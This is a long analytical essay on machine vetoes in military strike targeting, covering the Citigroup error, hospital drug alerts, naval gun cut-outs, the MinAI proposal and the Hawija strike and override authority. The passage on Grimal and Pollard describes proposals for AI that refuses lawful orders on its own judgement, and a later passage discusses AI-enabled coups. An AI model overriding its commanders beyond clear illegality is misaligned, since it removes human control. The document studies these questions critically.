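According to the FCA, a hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until eleven days after the error. The firm also cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, which suggests the old limit had been very loose.

A hard veto on strikes is dangerous if it checks each target separately. Suppose a plan has 349 aim points and the software refuses 58 of them. The refusals are a reason to doubt the other 291, since all 349 came from the same planners and probably the same data. Deleting the 58 and asking for a click to proceed with the rest would repeat Citigroup's mistake. A better rule would halt the whole plan once the refusals pass some number, until someone outside the unit has looked at it.

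Hard vetoes also change behaviour far more than soft ones do. The best test is a randomised trial, published by Strom and colleagues in 2010, of alerts for orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that interacts with it dangerously. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports that nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. Some got an ordinary pop-up that they could easily dismiss. The others got a "nearly hard stop" and had to telephone the pharmacy before they could continue.

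The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 hard alerts (57.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with 20 of 148 soft ones (13.5 per cent). But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-alert group had gone without a drug they needed. Penn Medicine, the health system involved, said none of them was harmed.

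If the 194 hard alerts had been soft, clinicians would have withheld about 85 fewer orders. But the hard stop also delayed four treatments. We would need to know how many dangerous bleeds were prevented by withholding those 85 orders to judge whether the hard stop was worthwhile. The trial's success measure doesn't tell us, because a patient who needed the drug and didn't get it would count as a success. Anyone testing a machine veto on strikes could make the same mistake by counting every abandoned strike as a life saved.

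According to TechTarget, a 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues concluded that hard stops have an important role in hospital software but need careful checks for harm and constant involvement of their users. One study in the review attributed doctors' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they encountered one, which is a decent argument for keeping the list of hard vetoes short.

Warships have had a very short list of hard vetoes for decades. A naval gun can swing far enough to hit its own ship, so it carries a firing cut-out, which breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the superstructure. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy manual, describes the common type. Shipyard staff sight along the barrel to map the directions in which it is safe to fire, and cut that map into a metal disc called a cam. As the gun turns and tilts, a plunger rides over the disc and,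 where the disc is high, pushes a lever that opens the circuit. The crew can still move the gun freely while the circuit is open, but they can't fire it.

The manual requires the cut-out cam to block fire only into fixed structure. It does not protect rigging, aerials, equipment that the crew could have moved, or people standing too close to the blast, because the Navy wanted each gun to have the widest possible field of fire. Peacetime crews were to aim clear of the rigging, and in war "these hazards must be accepted". The designers evidently saw that each item they added to a hard veto would make the gun less useful.

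On many of the largest guns, the cut-out was a hard veto on electrical firing but a soft veto on percussion firing, which uses a mechanical blow to the primer. It broke the electrical circuit, but the crew could still fire by percussion, and a warning light showed when the gun was in a danger zone. On the smaller 5-inch gun, the cut-out blocked both methods.

Ships still shot themselves, which the manual attributes to wrongly cut or misaligned cams and to mechanisms the crew had failed to maintain. A later Navy text, *System Alignment*, repeats the warning and tells crews to check the cams before each firing. *Gun Operation and Misfire Procedures* describes the opposite failure, in which one failed or misaligned switch can stop a loaded gun from firing when everything else is in order. So even a veto that checks only where a barrel is pointing needs regular testing for both kinds of failure.

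### What carries over to strikes

Soldiers would probably click through warnings out of habit, as doctors and traders do. The habit depends on how many warnings people see and how few of them matter, and nothing suggests that soldiers would be immune. Delay would also be a problem, as it is in medicine, and may be a worse one because a target, unlike most patients, may move in the meantime.

Other features of medical alerts don't transfer to strikes. When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the patient put at risk is also the one who needs the drug. A commander who overrides a veto mostly puts strangers at risk to benefit the commander's own side. The temptation to override is therefore probably stronger, and the people harmed can't complain as a patient can to a hospital.

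Citigroup's trader could cancel most of the order because the software sent it to the market in small parts over the day. Some mistakes in medicine can also be corrected afterwards. A missile does its damage all at once, so most of the protection against a mistaken strike has to work before release.

The largest difference between a strike veto and a prescription alert or a ship's gun cut-out is that the strike veto faces an enemy who may try to trigger it. A cut-out can be hard and nearly always right because it checks the fixed shape of its own ship. A strike veto has to assess a scene that opponents can rearrange once they work out what sets it off. A low rate of wrong blocks in trials would therefore be a poor guide to the rate after six months of war.

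### When a hard veto is worth its cost

A short calculation can compare an absolute block with a soft veto. Let *p* be the share of vetoes that are right, *a* the share of right vetoes that people lift, and *b* the share of wrong vetoes that they lift. Let *H* be the harm from a wrongful override and *D* the loss from giving up a lawful strike.

A soft veto produces wrongful overrides at a cost of *p × a × H* for each veto. An absolute block avoids those, but gives up the lawful strikes that people would have rescued, at a cost of *(1 − p) × b × D*. The absolute block is better when

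H / D > ((1 − p) / p) × (b / a)

In the earlier invented example, 80 of 100 vetoes are right and the person deciding judges correctly nine times in ten, so *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.9, and the right-hand side is 2.25. The absolute block is better if a wrongful override is more than 2.25 times as bad as a lost strike. If only 20 of the 100 vetoes are right, the threshold rises to 36, and the case for a soft veto is much stronger.

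If people override four vetoes in five without distinguishing right vetoes from wrong ones, *a* and *b* are both 0.8. With 80 right vetoes in 100, the threshold drops to 0.25, so the absolute block is better even if a lost strike is three times as bad as a wrongful override. A soft veto is only worth having if the people who can lift it know something the machine doesn't, or at least examine the case before deciding.

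There is no agreed scale for *H* and *D*, so the formula can't settle a real case. A rule-writer can still use it to identify what to measure, namely how often the veto is right and how well people tell right vetoes from wrong ones. A block that a distant authority can lift falls between a hard and a soft veto. It should have a lower *a* than a soft veto, because the authority is under less pressure, and a lower *b*, because some answers will come too late.

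### Emblems, listed sites and surrender

The best-developed case for a hard veto is the Australian proposal for "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, ask why a weapon's seeker could not recognise a Red Cross symbol and "abort an ordered strike". Their examples include a missile that hit a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it.

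The MinAI paper contrasts its proposal with Arkin's governor, which it calls maximally just because the governor tries to reason about everything the law permits, including proportionality. The paper considers such reasoning prone to error. MinAI would only block strikes, and only to protect a short list of targets: protected symbols and places, people signalling surrender (including by electronic beacon), and people who are out of the fight. The paper calls for these constraints to be "hard-coded rather than soft-coded", so that the weapon has less to interpret.

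In their account, no human lifts the veto once the weapon has applied it. Human judgement is exercised earlier, by the targeting staff, who supply the target data from outside the weapon and decide which protected objects and behaviours are expected. The weapon reacts only to unexpected ones. If the staff know about the clinic and have judged the strike lawful, the weapon continues the attack. If the clinic is unexpected, the weapon does not carry out the order and falls back on a fail-safe.

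MinAI is cleverer than it first looks because it settles in advance whether the staff took the clinic into account, which the screen can't determine just before release. It blocks the strike only if nobody had thought it through.

Clearing a protected site in advance moves the override to the planning stage, where it is harder to notice. Marking a hospital as expected has the same effect as lifting the veto on it. Staff who are tired of aborted strikes could mark every protected site in the district as expected, and the veto would then do nothing. A rule built on MinAI should treat each advance clearance as an override and require it to name one site, give the grounds, and lapse after a set time.

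Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of MinAI. Planners who trust the weapon to spot a Red Cross emblem may check less carefully themselves. If the seeker then missed a faded emblem, people would be worse off than they were without MinAI.

Emblems and listed sites suit a hard veto because the software's task is narrow and a crew is unlikely to identify the target more accurately than the seeker in the last seconds before impact. But a hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from inside it, and lists go out of date, so a distant authority should be able to lift the veto for a planned strike. Nobody has time to do that in the last seconds of a weapon's flight, so it is more sensible to abort and let the staff decide whether to order a second strike.

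Surrender is harder for a machine to recognise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the critics' view that autonomous weapons can't read the subtle cues that separate a fighter from someone trying to give up. This is a serious objection to letting a machine decide to fire, but a weaker one to letting it veto a strike. If the software misses a surrender, the strike goes ahead as it would have without a veto, unless people have checked less carefully because they relied on the software. If it wrongly detects a surrender, the force loses a strike. The force must therefore decide how many false alarms it can tolerate from a veto on surrender. Detecting a beacon or an agreed signal would produce fewer than trying to read gestures.

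### If the enemy fakes the signal

The main objection to hard vetoes is that an enemy who learns that a red cross stops a missile strike has a strong reason to paint red crosses on its trucks. Signals that are easier for a machine to recognise may also be easier to fake.

Galliott and Scholz reply first that using the emblem this way is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, though they admit that many fighters ignore the law. Their better reply is that the force can detect a fake. It can ask the Red Cross whether it has a facility there, and wide-area surveillance may pick up new emblems as they appear because they are so distinctive. Once the staff know about the fake, it is no longer unexpected and the weapon will ignore it.

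This reply mostly works for a building, where the enemy gains a delay and the force may lose one weapon. It works less well for a truck marked with a red cross, which can drive away before anyone has checked with Geneva. It hardly works for a faked surrender, which takes seconds and which nobody can clear in advance. In that case, the force has to accept some losses to trickery or give up the veto.

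An enemy could also try to fool the software's image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss the concern that someone could paint an emblem that a seeker recognises but a human can't see, or disguise a real one with marks that look like weathering. In one experiment, researchers put such marks on a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a 45-mph speed limit sign every time. Another team then tested a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, on the same kind of images, and it identified the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team but say that more research is needed. The two studies date from 2017 and 2018 and concerned road signs rather than weapon seekers, so a force would need to run its own tests.

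The MinAI proposal also includes publishing the system's code and images, so that outsiders can find weaknesses and poorer countries can use it. Publication would help honest testers and forgers about equally. On balance, it still seems right to publish the material for emblems, because emblems are meant to be recognised by everyone, but publishing the force's secret limits on collateral damage would be a mistake.

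If a target jams or damages the seeker, the decision to strike should go back to a person, at least when the weapon can still wait. One argument against this is that the weapon no longer needs the veto, because a humanitarian site wouldn't jam or damage the seeker. That argument is weak because a soldier with a jammer may be standing next to a real clinic. If jamming switches off the veto, the patients lose their protection because of something the soldier did.

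Fake emblems may do their worst damage slowly. If staff find that half the emblems in a city are false, they will start to clear strikes on marked sites routinely, including some on real hospitals. That is a reason to send each clearance to someone outside the unit, even though it takes longer.

### Proportionality and the duty to disobey

A soft veto suits proportionality because the software can forecast civilian harm but not the military advantage that harm must be weighed against, which depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may matter little on Monday but save a brigade on Tuesday. There is also no published limit on how many deaths are too many for destroying a bridge.

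A block on proportionality grounds should prompt the commander to review the strike and explain the decision. It should show the forecast and what has changed since approval, since "forecast up from 2 to 11 because a market has opened" is much more useful than "proportionality warning". It should also be rare, because if it appears on every strike in a city, commanders will routinely dismiss it, as clinicians do with drug alerts.

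Some checks do allow a hard veto. For example, software can reliably compare the latest damage estimate with the limit the approving commander may authorise. If the estimate exceeded that limit, the strike would be blocked until a more senior commander lifted the veto.

Grimal and Pollard would go much further in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They start from the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders and ask whether a machine should have the same duty. The duty varies by country. By their account, a soldier in the United States may disobey only a clearly unlawful order. Germany also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve the purposes of the service, which gives a soldier more grounds to refuse.

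Grimal and Pollard want a future AI to continuously assess proportionality, look for human failings such as revenge, and refuse an order that shows human error even if the order complies with the law of war. They argue that commanders will have to use such systems as part of their duty to take precautions, and should respect the refusals.

But the analogy with soldiers, if taken seriously, points towards a narrower veto. The American rule sets a high bar because a subordinate usually sees less of the battle than the commander does, and an army in which everyone reargued proportionality could hardly function. The missing context stops mattering only when the illegality is plain, as with an order to shoot prisoners. Targeting software is in much the same position as the subordinate. On this argument, a hard veto should cover only manifest illegality, and doubtful cases should get a soft one.

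Grimal and Pollard could answer that future machines will have more information than the commander. Their argument assumes AI with enough decision-making ability to count, on its face, as conscious, and for such a system the narrow rule might be too cautious. They compare the veto to an airliner's anti-stall device, which corrects a pilot's error, but acknowledge that a faulty one led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max fleet. A machine that corrects its operator needs to be right about the facts, and the operator needs a way to override it when it is wrong.

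Another reason to keep the hard veto narrow is that every aircraft runs the same software. When one soldier refuses an order, the commander can ask someone else. But an error in how the software assesses proportionality would block lawful strikes by every aircraft throughout a campaign.

The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and *Programmed to Obey* (2025) places great value on the human capacity to show mercy by holding back from a lawful strike. A veto confined to manifest illegality will never block such a strike. But restraint doesn't require a machine's veto, since anyone who thinks a lawful strike is wrong can use the stop. The danger is that crews come to treat the absence of a veto as an instruction to fire.

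### Matching the veto to the rule

The suggestions below apply to both planned and hurried strikes, but not to self-defence against incoming fire, where a mistaken veto can get people killed by delaying their response.

| Rule | Suggested veto | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon points at the force's own ship or a fixed friendly structure | Hard; nobody can lift it | The shape is known and doesn't change, and no enemy can alter it. Crews should test the block before use. |
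| The seeker finds a protected emblem that the staff did not expect | Hard for that weapon, which aborts; staff may clear the site for a later strike | Nobody has time to check, and a surprise means that nobody weighed the harm. |
| The target is on the no-strike list | Hard; a distant authority can lift it | The check is simple, but lists go out of date and a site can lose its protection. |
| The target gives an agreed signal of surrender | Hard for that attack | Killing someone who has surrendered is plainly unlawful. The force must accept some losses to fakes. |
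| The damage estimate exceeds the approving commander's limit | Hard for that commander; a more senior one can lift it | The software only has to compare two numbers. |
| The harm may be excessive, but is within the commander's limit | Soft, with a stated reason | The commander knows the military advantage and the software doesn't. |
| The data behind the target are old or suspect | Soft; fresh evidence clears it | Bad data are a reason to look again, and the strike may still be lawful. |
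| The software refuses many targets in one plan | Hard for the whole plan until someone outside the unit reviews it | The refusals suggest a shared mistake, as they did at Citigroup. |

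## Choosing who may override, and at what echelon

Several of the vetoes suggested above leave the override to "a distant authority" or "a more senior commander", but a working rule has to name an office. The plausible candidates are the operator, the commander who ordered the strike, that commander's superior, a legal adviser, a higher headquarters, a national representative in a coalition, and a minister or head of government.

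The table compares them on five points. The entries are rough judgements, and the human precedents below support some better than others.

| Candidate | What they can see | Do they want the strike? | Speed | Can anyone hold them responsible? | Independent of the blocked commander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The latest sensor picture, seldom the intelligence | Usually follows the order | Fastest | Yes, but will point to the order | No |
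| Commander who ordered the strike | The plan, the estimate and the military advantage | Yes | Fast | Yes, clearly | No |
| That commander's superior | The wider campaign, and the case second-hand | Often, having set the goal | Fairly fast | Yes, clearly | Partly |
| Legal adviser | Whatever the staff show | No formal stake, but part of the team | Fairly fast | Weakly, because advisers do not command | Partly |
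| Higher headquarters | More intelligence sources, less of the scene | Less attached to any one target | Slower | Only if the rule names a person | Mostly |
| National representative | Whatever the partner shares | Torn between the alliance and home | Slower | Yes, to their own government | Yes, if outside the unit that flies the strike |
| Minister or head of government | A short briefing | Depends on the politics | Slowest | Politically, and less easily in court | Yes, unless they asked for the strike |

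### The operator and the commander who gave the order

The argument for letting the operator override a veto is that someone must make the final check before a strike. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, on the law's expectation that the human at the end of the chain makes the final assessment of proportionality. However, the operator may not be able to see much of the situation.

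The Dutch commission of inquiry into a 2015 air strike on the town of Hawija, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), describes an October 2014 mission over Iraq in which a Dutch F-16 pilot released a laser-guided bomb, then steered it onto waste ground after two unidentified vehicles appeared near the target. But on preplanned strikes, pilots often released their weapons from kilometres away, too far to see whether civilians were near the target. They could not divert satellite-guided bombs, and they had no means of judging the intelligence.

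Diverting the bomb stopped a strike, which operators are well placed to do. Lifting a veto is harder, because the operator would usually need to know why the machine objected and whether the staff had already considered that objection. A rule should therefore let operators override almost no vetoes.

DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, and the same objection applies to overrides. Naming an operator as the override authority would meet that description but add little judgement.

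The commander who ordered the strike knows most about its military advantage and can answer at once. If the override proves wrong, everyone knows whose decision it was. But the commander has already decided that the strike should go ahead, and accepting the veto can mean admitting a mistake in front of the staff. In the earlier example, the commander is the right person to ask whether the staff knew about the clinic, but should not judge alone whether the answer is good enough.

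### How the damage estimate picks the echelon

Armed forces have long sent risky strikes up the chain of command for approval. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US planners used software to forecast the civilian harm from a given weapon, fuze, angle and time of day. Human Rights Watch reported that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had to personally authorise any target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon analyst, recalled a slightly lower threshold in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. He said a strike on Saddam Hussein could go ahead with up to 29 expected deaths, but at 30 the planners had to seek approval from Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush.

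According to a Senate question printed in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), the threshold was fifty deaths, and Rumsfeld approved more than fifty such strikes. A threshold of thirty has better support, and the higher figure may come from confusing the threshold with the number of strikes. These differences would matter in a written rule. A strike estimated at exactly thirty would go to a higher echelon under "thirty or more" but not under "more than thirty", and a threshold in casualties rather than deaths would normally count the wounded too.

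By 2007 the military had dropped the figure of thirty and classified its approval process, according to Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), but expected casualties still determined who had to sign. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the later campaign against ISIS had ceilings of up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, and that the riskiest missions needed White House approval.

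The Hawija commission explains how the system worked in that campaign:

1. Analysts work through five levels of collateral damage estimate. At each level they try to reduce the harm by changing the weapon, the fuze or the angle of attack.
2. If a risk to civilians remains at the fifth level, a result known as "CDE-5 High", they estimate the number of casualties.
3. They compare that number with the Noncombatant Cut-off Value, a ceiling that political leaders set. The ceiling can vary by area, mission, weapon, enemy or period.
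4. A commander who wants to exceed the ceiling must ask a superior. For sensitive targets the request can go all the way to the US president.

The casualty estimate in the second step combines three quantities for each affected area:

expected casualties = area × population density × casualty factor

The density comes from tables, and the factor is 1.0 or 0.25 depending on the distance from the target. In an invented example, a nearby building has 2,000 square metres of floor and one person per 100 square metres. At a factor of 1.0, it adds 20 casualties to the estimate. A building farther away, with 4,000 square metres and the same density, adds 10 at a factor of 0.25. Garlasco's version of the 2003 rule would have sent a strike with this total of 30 to Rumsfeld, but Human Rights Watch's version would not have.

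This system carries over to machine vetoes more directly than anything from medicine or banking, because it already uses forecast harm to determine which office may approve a strike. If the software finds that a strike exceeds one commander's ceiling, the decision can go to the next commander whose ceiling covers it. Hawija also shows how the method can fail.

The target there was a group of warehouses where ISIS built car bombs. Planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs, which apparently put estimated civilian casualties above the ceiling, which was then zero. They switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter ones. The new estimate was one civilian casualty, a guard, by day and none at night, so a night strike met the limit. Dutch F-16s carried it out on the night of 2 June 2015. Explosives stored in the warehouses blew up, and at least 70 civilians died.

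The American method leaves out secondary explosions because analysts cannot predict them consistently. Commanders are supposed to allow for them from experience. The estimate used to decide who could approve the strike therefore excluded the hazard that killed most of the people. The method also doesn't help when the force misidentifies the target. According to American guidance quoted by the commission, such mistakes account for most collateral damage incidents. If analysts mistake a school for a barracks, they will count the people inside as fighters, and the estimate may be zero.

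A force should not use a casualty estimate to choose who may lift a veto that calls that same estimate into question. If software had warned of a large secondary explosion at Hawija, the old estimate of zero would have left the override at the lowest echelon. The force should set the echelon by the higher of the staff's figure and the machine's, and send the case up a level when the machine flags the data as doubtful but cannot produce a figure. The Cove suggests some triggers that do not depend on the casualty estimate, such as a target recommendation from a partner's system.

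A missing estimate should also count as exceeding the ceiling, or it will have the same effect as the missing price at Citigroup. In 2003 US forces launched fifty hurried air strikes at Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch found that none killed its intended target and that four killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had not done adequate estimates for all these strikes because time seemed too short.

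Planners also have an incentive to get under a threshold. A ceiling should encourage them to choose lighter bombs, but they can get the same result on paper by understating the population density. Most of a threshold's benefit may come from changes that planners make before they ask for approval. In 2003, Central Command listed 24 to 28 high-risk targets and briefed them up to President Bush, and US forces hit 20. If that is typical, senior leaders reject few of the strikes that reach them.

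### The red card and what its holder knew

In a coalition, a national officer can refuse a strike on behalf of their country. The Dutch call this officer the red card holder. A Dutch defence minister explained in written answers (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (SP)*, 2023) that the holder checks each mission against the law of war, Dutch instructions on the use of force and the country's grounds for taking part. If the mission fails the check, the coalition cannot give it to Dutch forces.

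The coalition's air commander had operational control of the Dutch aircraft but could not lift a red card. Only the Dutch chain of command could reverse a Dutch refusal, first through the detachment commander in Jordan and then through The Hague. A red card holder who was in doubt had to consult superiors. The coalition could still offer the target to another country, so a machine veto that might block the strike for everyone in a shared targeting system would reach further than a red card, which blocks only one country's participation.

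Dutch red card holders in Qatar could accept a strike on their own if the estimate predicted damage to buildings but no civilian casualties. If the estimate was higher, they had to refuse the strike or call their superiors. They once consulted The Hague about a chlorine plant with a higher estimate, and the Netherlands declined the mission. The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija found no sign that a holder had ever used a red card during a strike, though holders sometimes declined targets early.

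The Dutch holders saw little of the intelligence. The Netherlands does not belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One holder recalled that the Americans sometimes let the Dutch read something in a corner, and that the Americans' faces sometimes showed what they thought of a target. In a follow-up to its report, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes a Dutch officer who had to consent to a strike in October 2014 without seeing the damage calculations. It concludes that the Dutch legal check rested on trust.

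At Hawija the CIA had confirmed the target but noted the risk to an adjacent residential neighbourhood. Neither Dutch holder knew of the note. One remembered no housing within a few hundred metres. The other knew that people walked home from a mosque through the industrial area, so the Dutch had the attack moved from 21:00 to after midnight. The commission considered that change careful and did not think the Americans had deliberately withheld the note, but it faulted the Netherlands for not posting a lawyer or an intelligence officer with the holders in Qatar.

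Denmark had sent both from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was usually because their intelligence officer had found the intelligence inadequate. That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the power to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot examine the case.

The minister later told parliament that experts had separately assessed the danger of secondary explosions. The commission could find no such assessment. The two holders thought "experts" might mean them, but said they had not made one. If an override rule requires "expert review" without naming the expert, the review could easily go undone in the same way.

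The formal red card holder also commanded the unit that flew the strikes. That commander left the Hawija decision to a delegate in Qatar and relied entirely on the American information. When the Dutch returned for a second deployment in 2018, they gave the role to an officer in Qatar, outside the flying unit.

The surviving records made this hard to reconstruct. The commission found little about the damage estimate and could not establish how long anyone had watched the area for civilians. The holders and their liaison officer disagreed about who had attended a key targeting meeting. In 2022 the defence ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video from the morning after the strike. The video turned up in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. The ministry's archive had held it since November 2024. It showed destruction in the neighbouring residential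 area.

The case supports a rule that nobody may lift a machine veto without seeing the data that triggered it. If secrecy rules keep those data from a national representative, the representative should still be able to refuse the strike but not to release it. Even after a partner overrides a veto, each country's own officer should have to agree before that country's aircraft or other forces take part.

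### Why the legal adviser should not hold the override

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of international armed conflicts, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Commanders still make the decision, so they may normally reject the advice, but they are responsible for the result.

Legal advice can carry more weight in practice than its advisory status suggests, because few commanders want to explain later why they ignored written advice from a lawyer. The Hawija commission traces the American casualty ceilings to October 2001, when a drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view. A Central Command lawyer, who had no formal veto, advised against firing because four other people were present, and did not accept the argument that they were bodyguards. This was probably the missed chance that Deptula blames on restrictive rules.

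Lawyers are poor candidates to lift a veto that cites the law, even though they know the rules and the strike is not theirs. They depend on the commander's staff for the facts, and a lawyer who releases strikes is no longer an adviser. The commander could then hide behind the lawyer's signature, and the lawyer could say that the commander had supplied the facts. The Cove's proposed script for legal officers keeps the roles separate. The lawyer asks questions, including whether the force's own rules of engagement permit the strike, regardless of the standard the partner's tool reflects, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The commander acknowledges the questions and makes the decision.

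It is better to let the lawyer's opinion determine who decides. If the lawyer agrees that the veto is mistaken, the usual override authority can lift it. If the lawyer objects, the case goes up one echelon with the objection attached. This keeps the decision with commanders but stops them from quietly discarding the lawyer's advice.

This only works if the lawyer is present when the decision is made. The Dutch posted their lawyer to Jordan because of the Five Eyes restrictions, and the lawyer played no part in choosing targets in Qatar. A replacement started work in Qatar in late June 2015, a few weeks after the Hawija strike.

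### Delegation or central control

Mission command is the military doctrine that a senior commander should state the purpose and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under this doctrine, the override would belong to someone near the fighting, who sees changes first and whose troops may suffer from a delay. Supporters of central control reply that people near the fighting are also the most committed to the strike, and that different commanders will use the same power differently.

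The two sides partly disagree about where the relevant facts are. A local commander probably knows best whether a truck has moved, but the information on whether a building is still a clinic may be in a database at a headquarters thousands of kilometres away. The authority to override should go to whoever can check the disputed fact, so different vetoes on the same strike may go to different people.

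Central control has drawbacks. A US Air Force official complained in 2015 that three-quarters of bombing sorties returned without dropping a weapon because of the zero-casualty ceiling, though aircraft also return when they find nothing to attack. PBS reported that drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fell sharply after the United States began to require near-certainty that civilians would be safe. Neither account shows how many of the strikes that were not carried out would have been lawful or useful.

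High rank does not guarantee detachment either. The American general who commanded the coalition wanted the Hawija strike carried out as soon as possible, and the commission concluded that he knowingly took a risk despite thin intelligence and the housing nearby. An Iraqi officer who approved the strike and later became defence minister said he would have approved it even if he had foreseen the outcome.

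Extra layers of approval did not help much either. The plan passed a working group, a coordination board, an approval board and two deputy commanders before the Dutch accepted it, but all of them drew on much the same intelligence. The coordination board's papers listed about six detections of home-made explosives at the site, but nobody realised how large the quantity was. A local superior can review the same file sooner, so a higher headquarters is worth the delay only if it has different information or less reason to want the strike.

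### If only the leader can override

Sending the hardest cases to the top could make it easier for a leader to seize power, even though it looks cautious. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove much of that need. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but that safeguard is lost if machines that obey the head of government take over their work.

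A machine veto could replace some human refusals, since the software might block an attack on civilians that a frightened crew would carry out. But if only the head of government can override the veto, the protection fails when that leader gives the unlawful order.

A veto that only the leader can lift still restrains everyone else, and the leader could order the strike even without a veto system. This supports central control as a guard against ordinary misconduct by a unit. The argument is weaker for a coup, because the veto may lead others to relax their own checks.

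Another reply is that an override only permits a strike. A crew can still refuse to release the weapon, and anyone with a stop can still use it. This holds as long as people remain in the chain and the override does not disable their stops, but not for a weapon that fires automatically once the veto is overridden.

Letting more people override a veto would prevent a monopoly on that power, but it would also give more people a chance to release a bad strike. It makes more sense to require agreement from someone the leader cannot easily dismiss, and to allow no override for a few plainly unlawful acts, such as attacking people who have surrendered. A leader should need the same agreement to delete a veto through a software update.

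### What command responsibility requires

Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, the fact that a subordinate broke the law does not absolve superiors who knew of the breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and who failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but The Cove treats command responsibility as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

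A person who lifts a veto and so releases an unlawful strike has taken part in the decision, not merely failed to supervise it, and may be directly responsible for it. Articles 86 and 87 matter most for the superiors who hear about the override.

A veto notice is the kind of information Article 86 describes. Suppose a colonel overrides a block that cites a working hospital, and the system immediately notifies a general who could still halt the strike. If the strike is unlawful and the general ignores the notice, the general will find it hard to claim ignorance later. If the notice arrives after impact, the general can no longer prevent the breach but may still have to investigate, punish and report it.

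There is reason to send notices only to a few people with the power to act. If forty officers receive a message and each assumes that another will deal with it, the message may raise awkward legal questions for all of them without leading anyone to intervene.

A superior's approval does not absolve subordinates. The operator must still refuse a plainly unlawful order, and the commander who ordered the strike must still cancel it if it becomes clear that the strike is unlawful. An override that turns out badly is not automatically a crime; whether it is one depends on what the person knew, or should have concluded, at the time.

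The articles are also a reason not to give the override to an adviser or an anonymous office. They apply to superiors, meaning people with control over subordinates, and advisers usually lack that control. A record that reads "Headquarters approved" doesn't identify who made the decision. The rule should name a post, and the system should record who held it at the time of the override.

Hawija shows the risk of leaving the report to someone with a stake in the strike. The detachment commander was responsible for the after-action report, which did not mention suspected civilian deaths. The commission concluded in 2026 that the report should have mentioned them, and noted that the defence ministry took eight months to tell prosecutors.

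### A sample matrix and a test

The matrix below applies these arguments to planned strikes. Anyone listed in it may stop a strike at any time. The legal adviser has no column because the adviser's objection moves a case up one echelon. A national representative may refuse any strike by that country's forces and is the only officer in the coalition who can start the process of lifting a national limit.

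| Veto | Operator | Commander who ordered the strike | That commander's superior | Higher headquarters | Minister or head of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data are old or suspect | Can supply evidence | Can lift with fresh evidence that someone else has checked | Can lift | Not needed | Not needed |
| Harm may be excessive, but is within the commander's limit | No | Can lift alone only if the approval already weighed the same facts | Can lift | Not needed | Not needed |
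| Estimate exceeds the commander's limit | No | No | Can lift up to own limit | Can lift up to its limit | Can lift above that, with a second official's agreement |
| Target is on the no-strike list | No | No | No | Can lift, with a written legal opinion | Only for sites that national rules reserve |
| Software refuses many targets in one plan | No | No | No | Can lift after an outside review | Not needed |
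| Unexpected emblem or signal of surrender | No | No | No | Not for this attack; may later clear an emblem site | Not for this attack |
| Weapon points at own ship or a fixed friendly structure | No | No | No | No | No |

A single rule that nobody may alone lift a veto of their own order could simplify the matrix. It works well in the clinic case, where the commander explains what the staff knew and the superior decides.

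The rule works less well for a proportionality warning that repeats what the commander has already considered. Suppose the approval records two expected civilian casualties and the reasons for accepting them, and the software then blocks the strike because it forecasts the same two. Referring the veto to a superior would add delay, and the superior would know less about the military advantage. The matrix therefore lets the commander lift this veto alone. If the forecast has risen to eleven, the commander has not yet weighed the new facts, and the rule should apply.

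The wording also leaves gaps. The Dutch detachment commander did not order the Hawija strike, so the rule would have let that commander lift a veto on their own unit's mission. A general who presses a subordinate to order a strike could lift the veto as an apparently independent superior. A commander could cancel a blocked order, have a deputy reissue it, and override the new veto. To close these gaps, "own order" should include any strike that a person requested, urged or would carry out, and the veto should still apply to the target when someone reissues the order.

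A head of government has no superior who can approve an override. If the software blocks a strike that the head of government has ordered, the rule either forbids the override or requires agreement from someone of lower rank. Requiring that agreement is useful only if the lower-ranking person can refuse without losing their job.

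## Deciding whether an override needs a second human key

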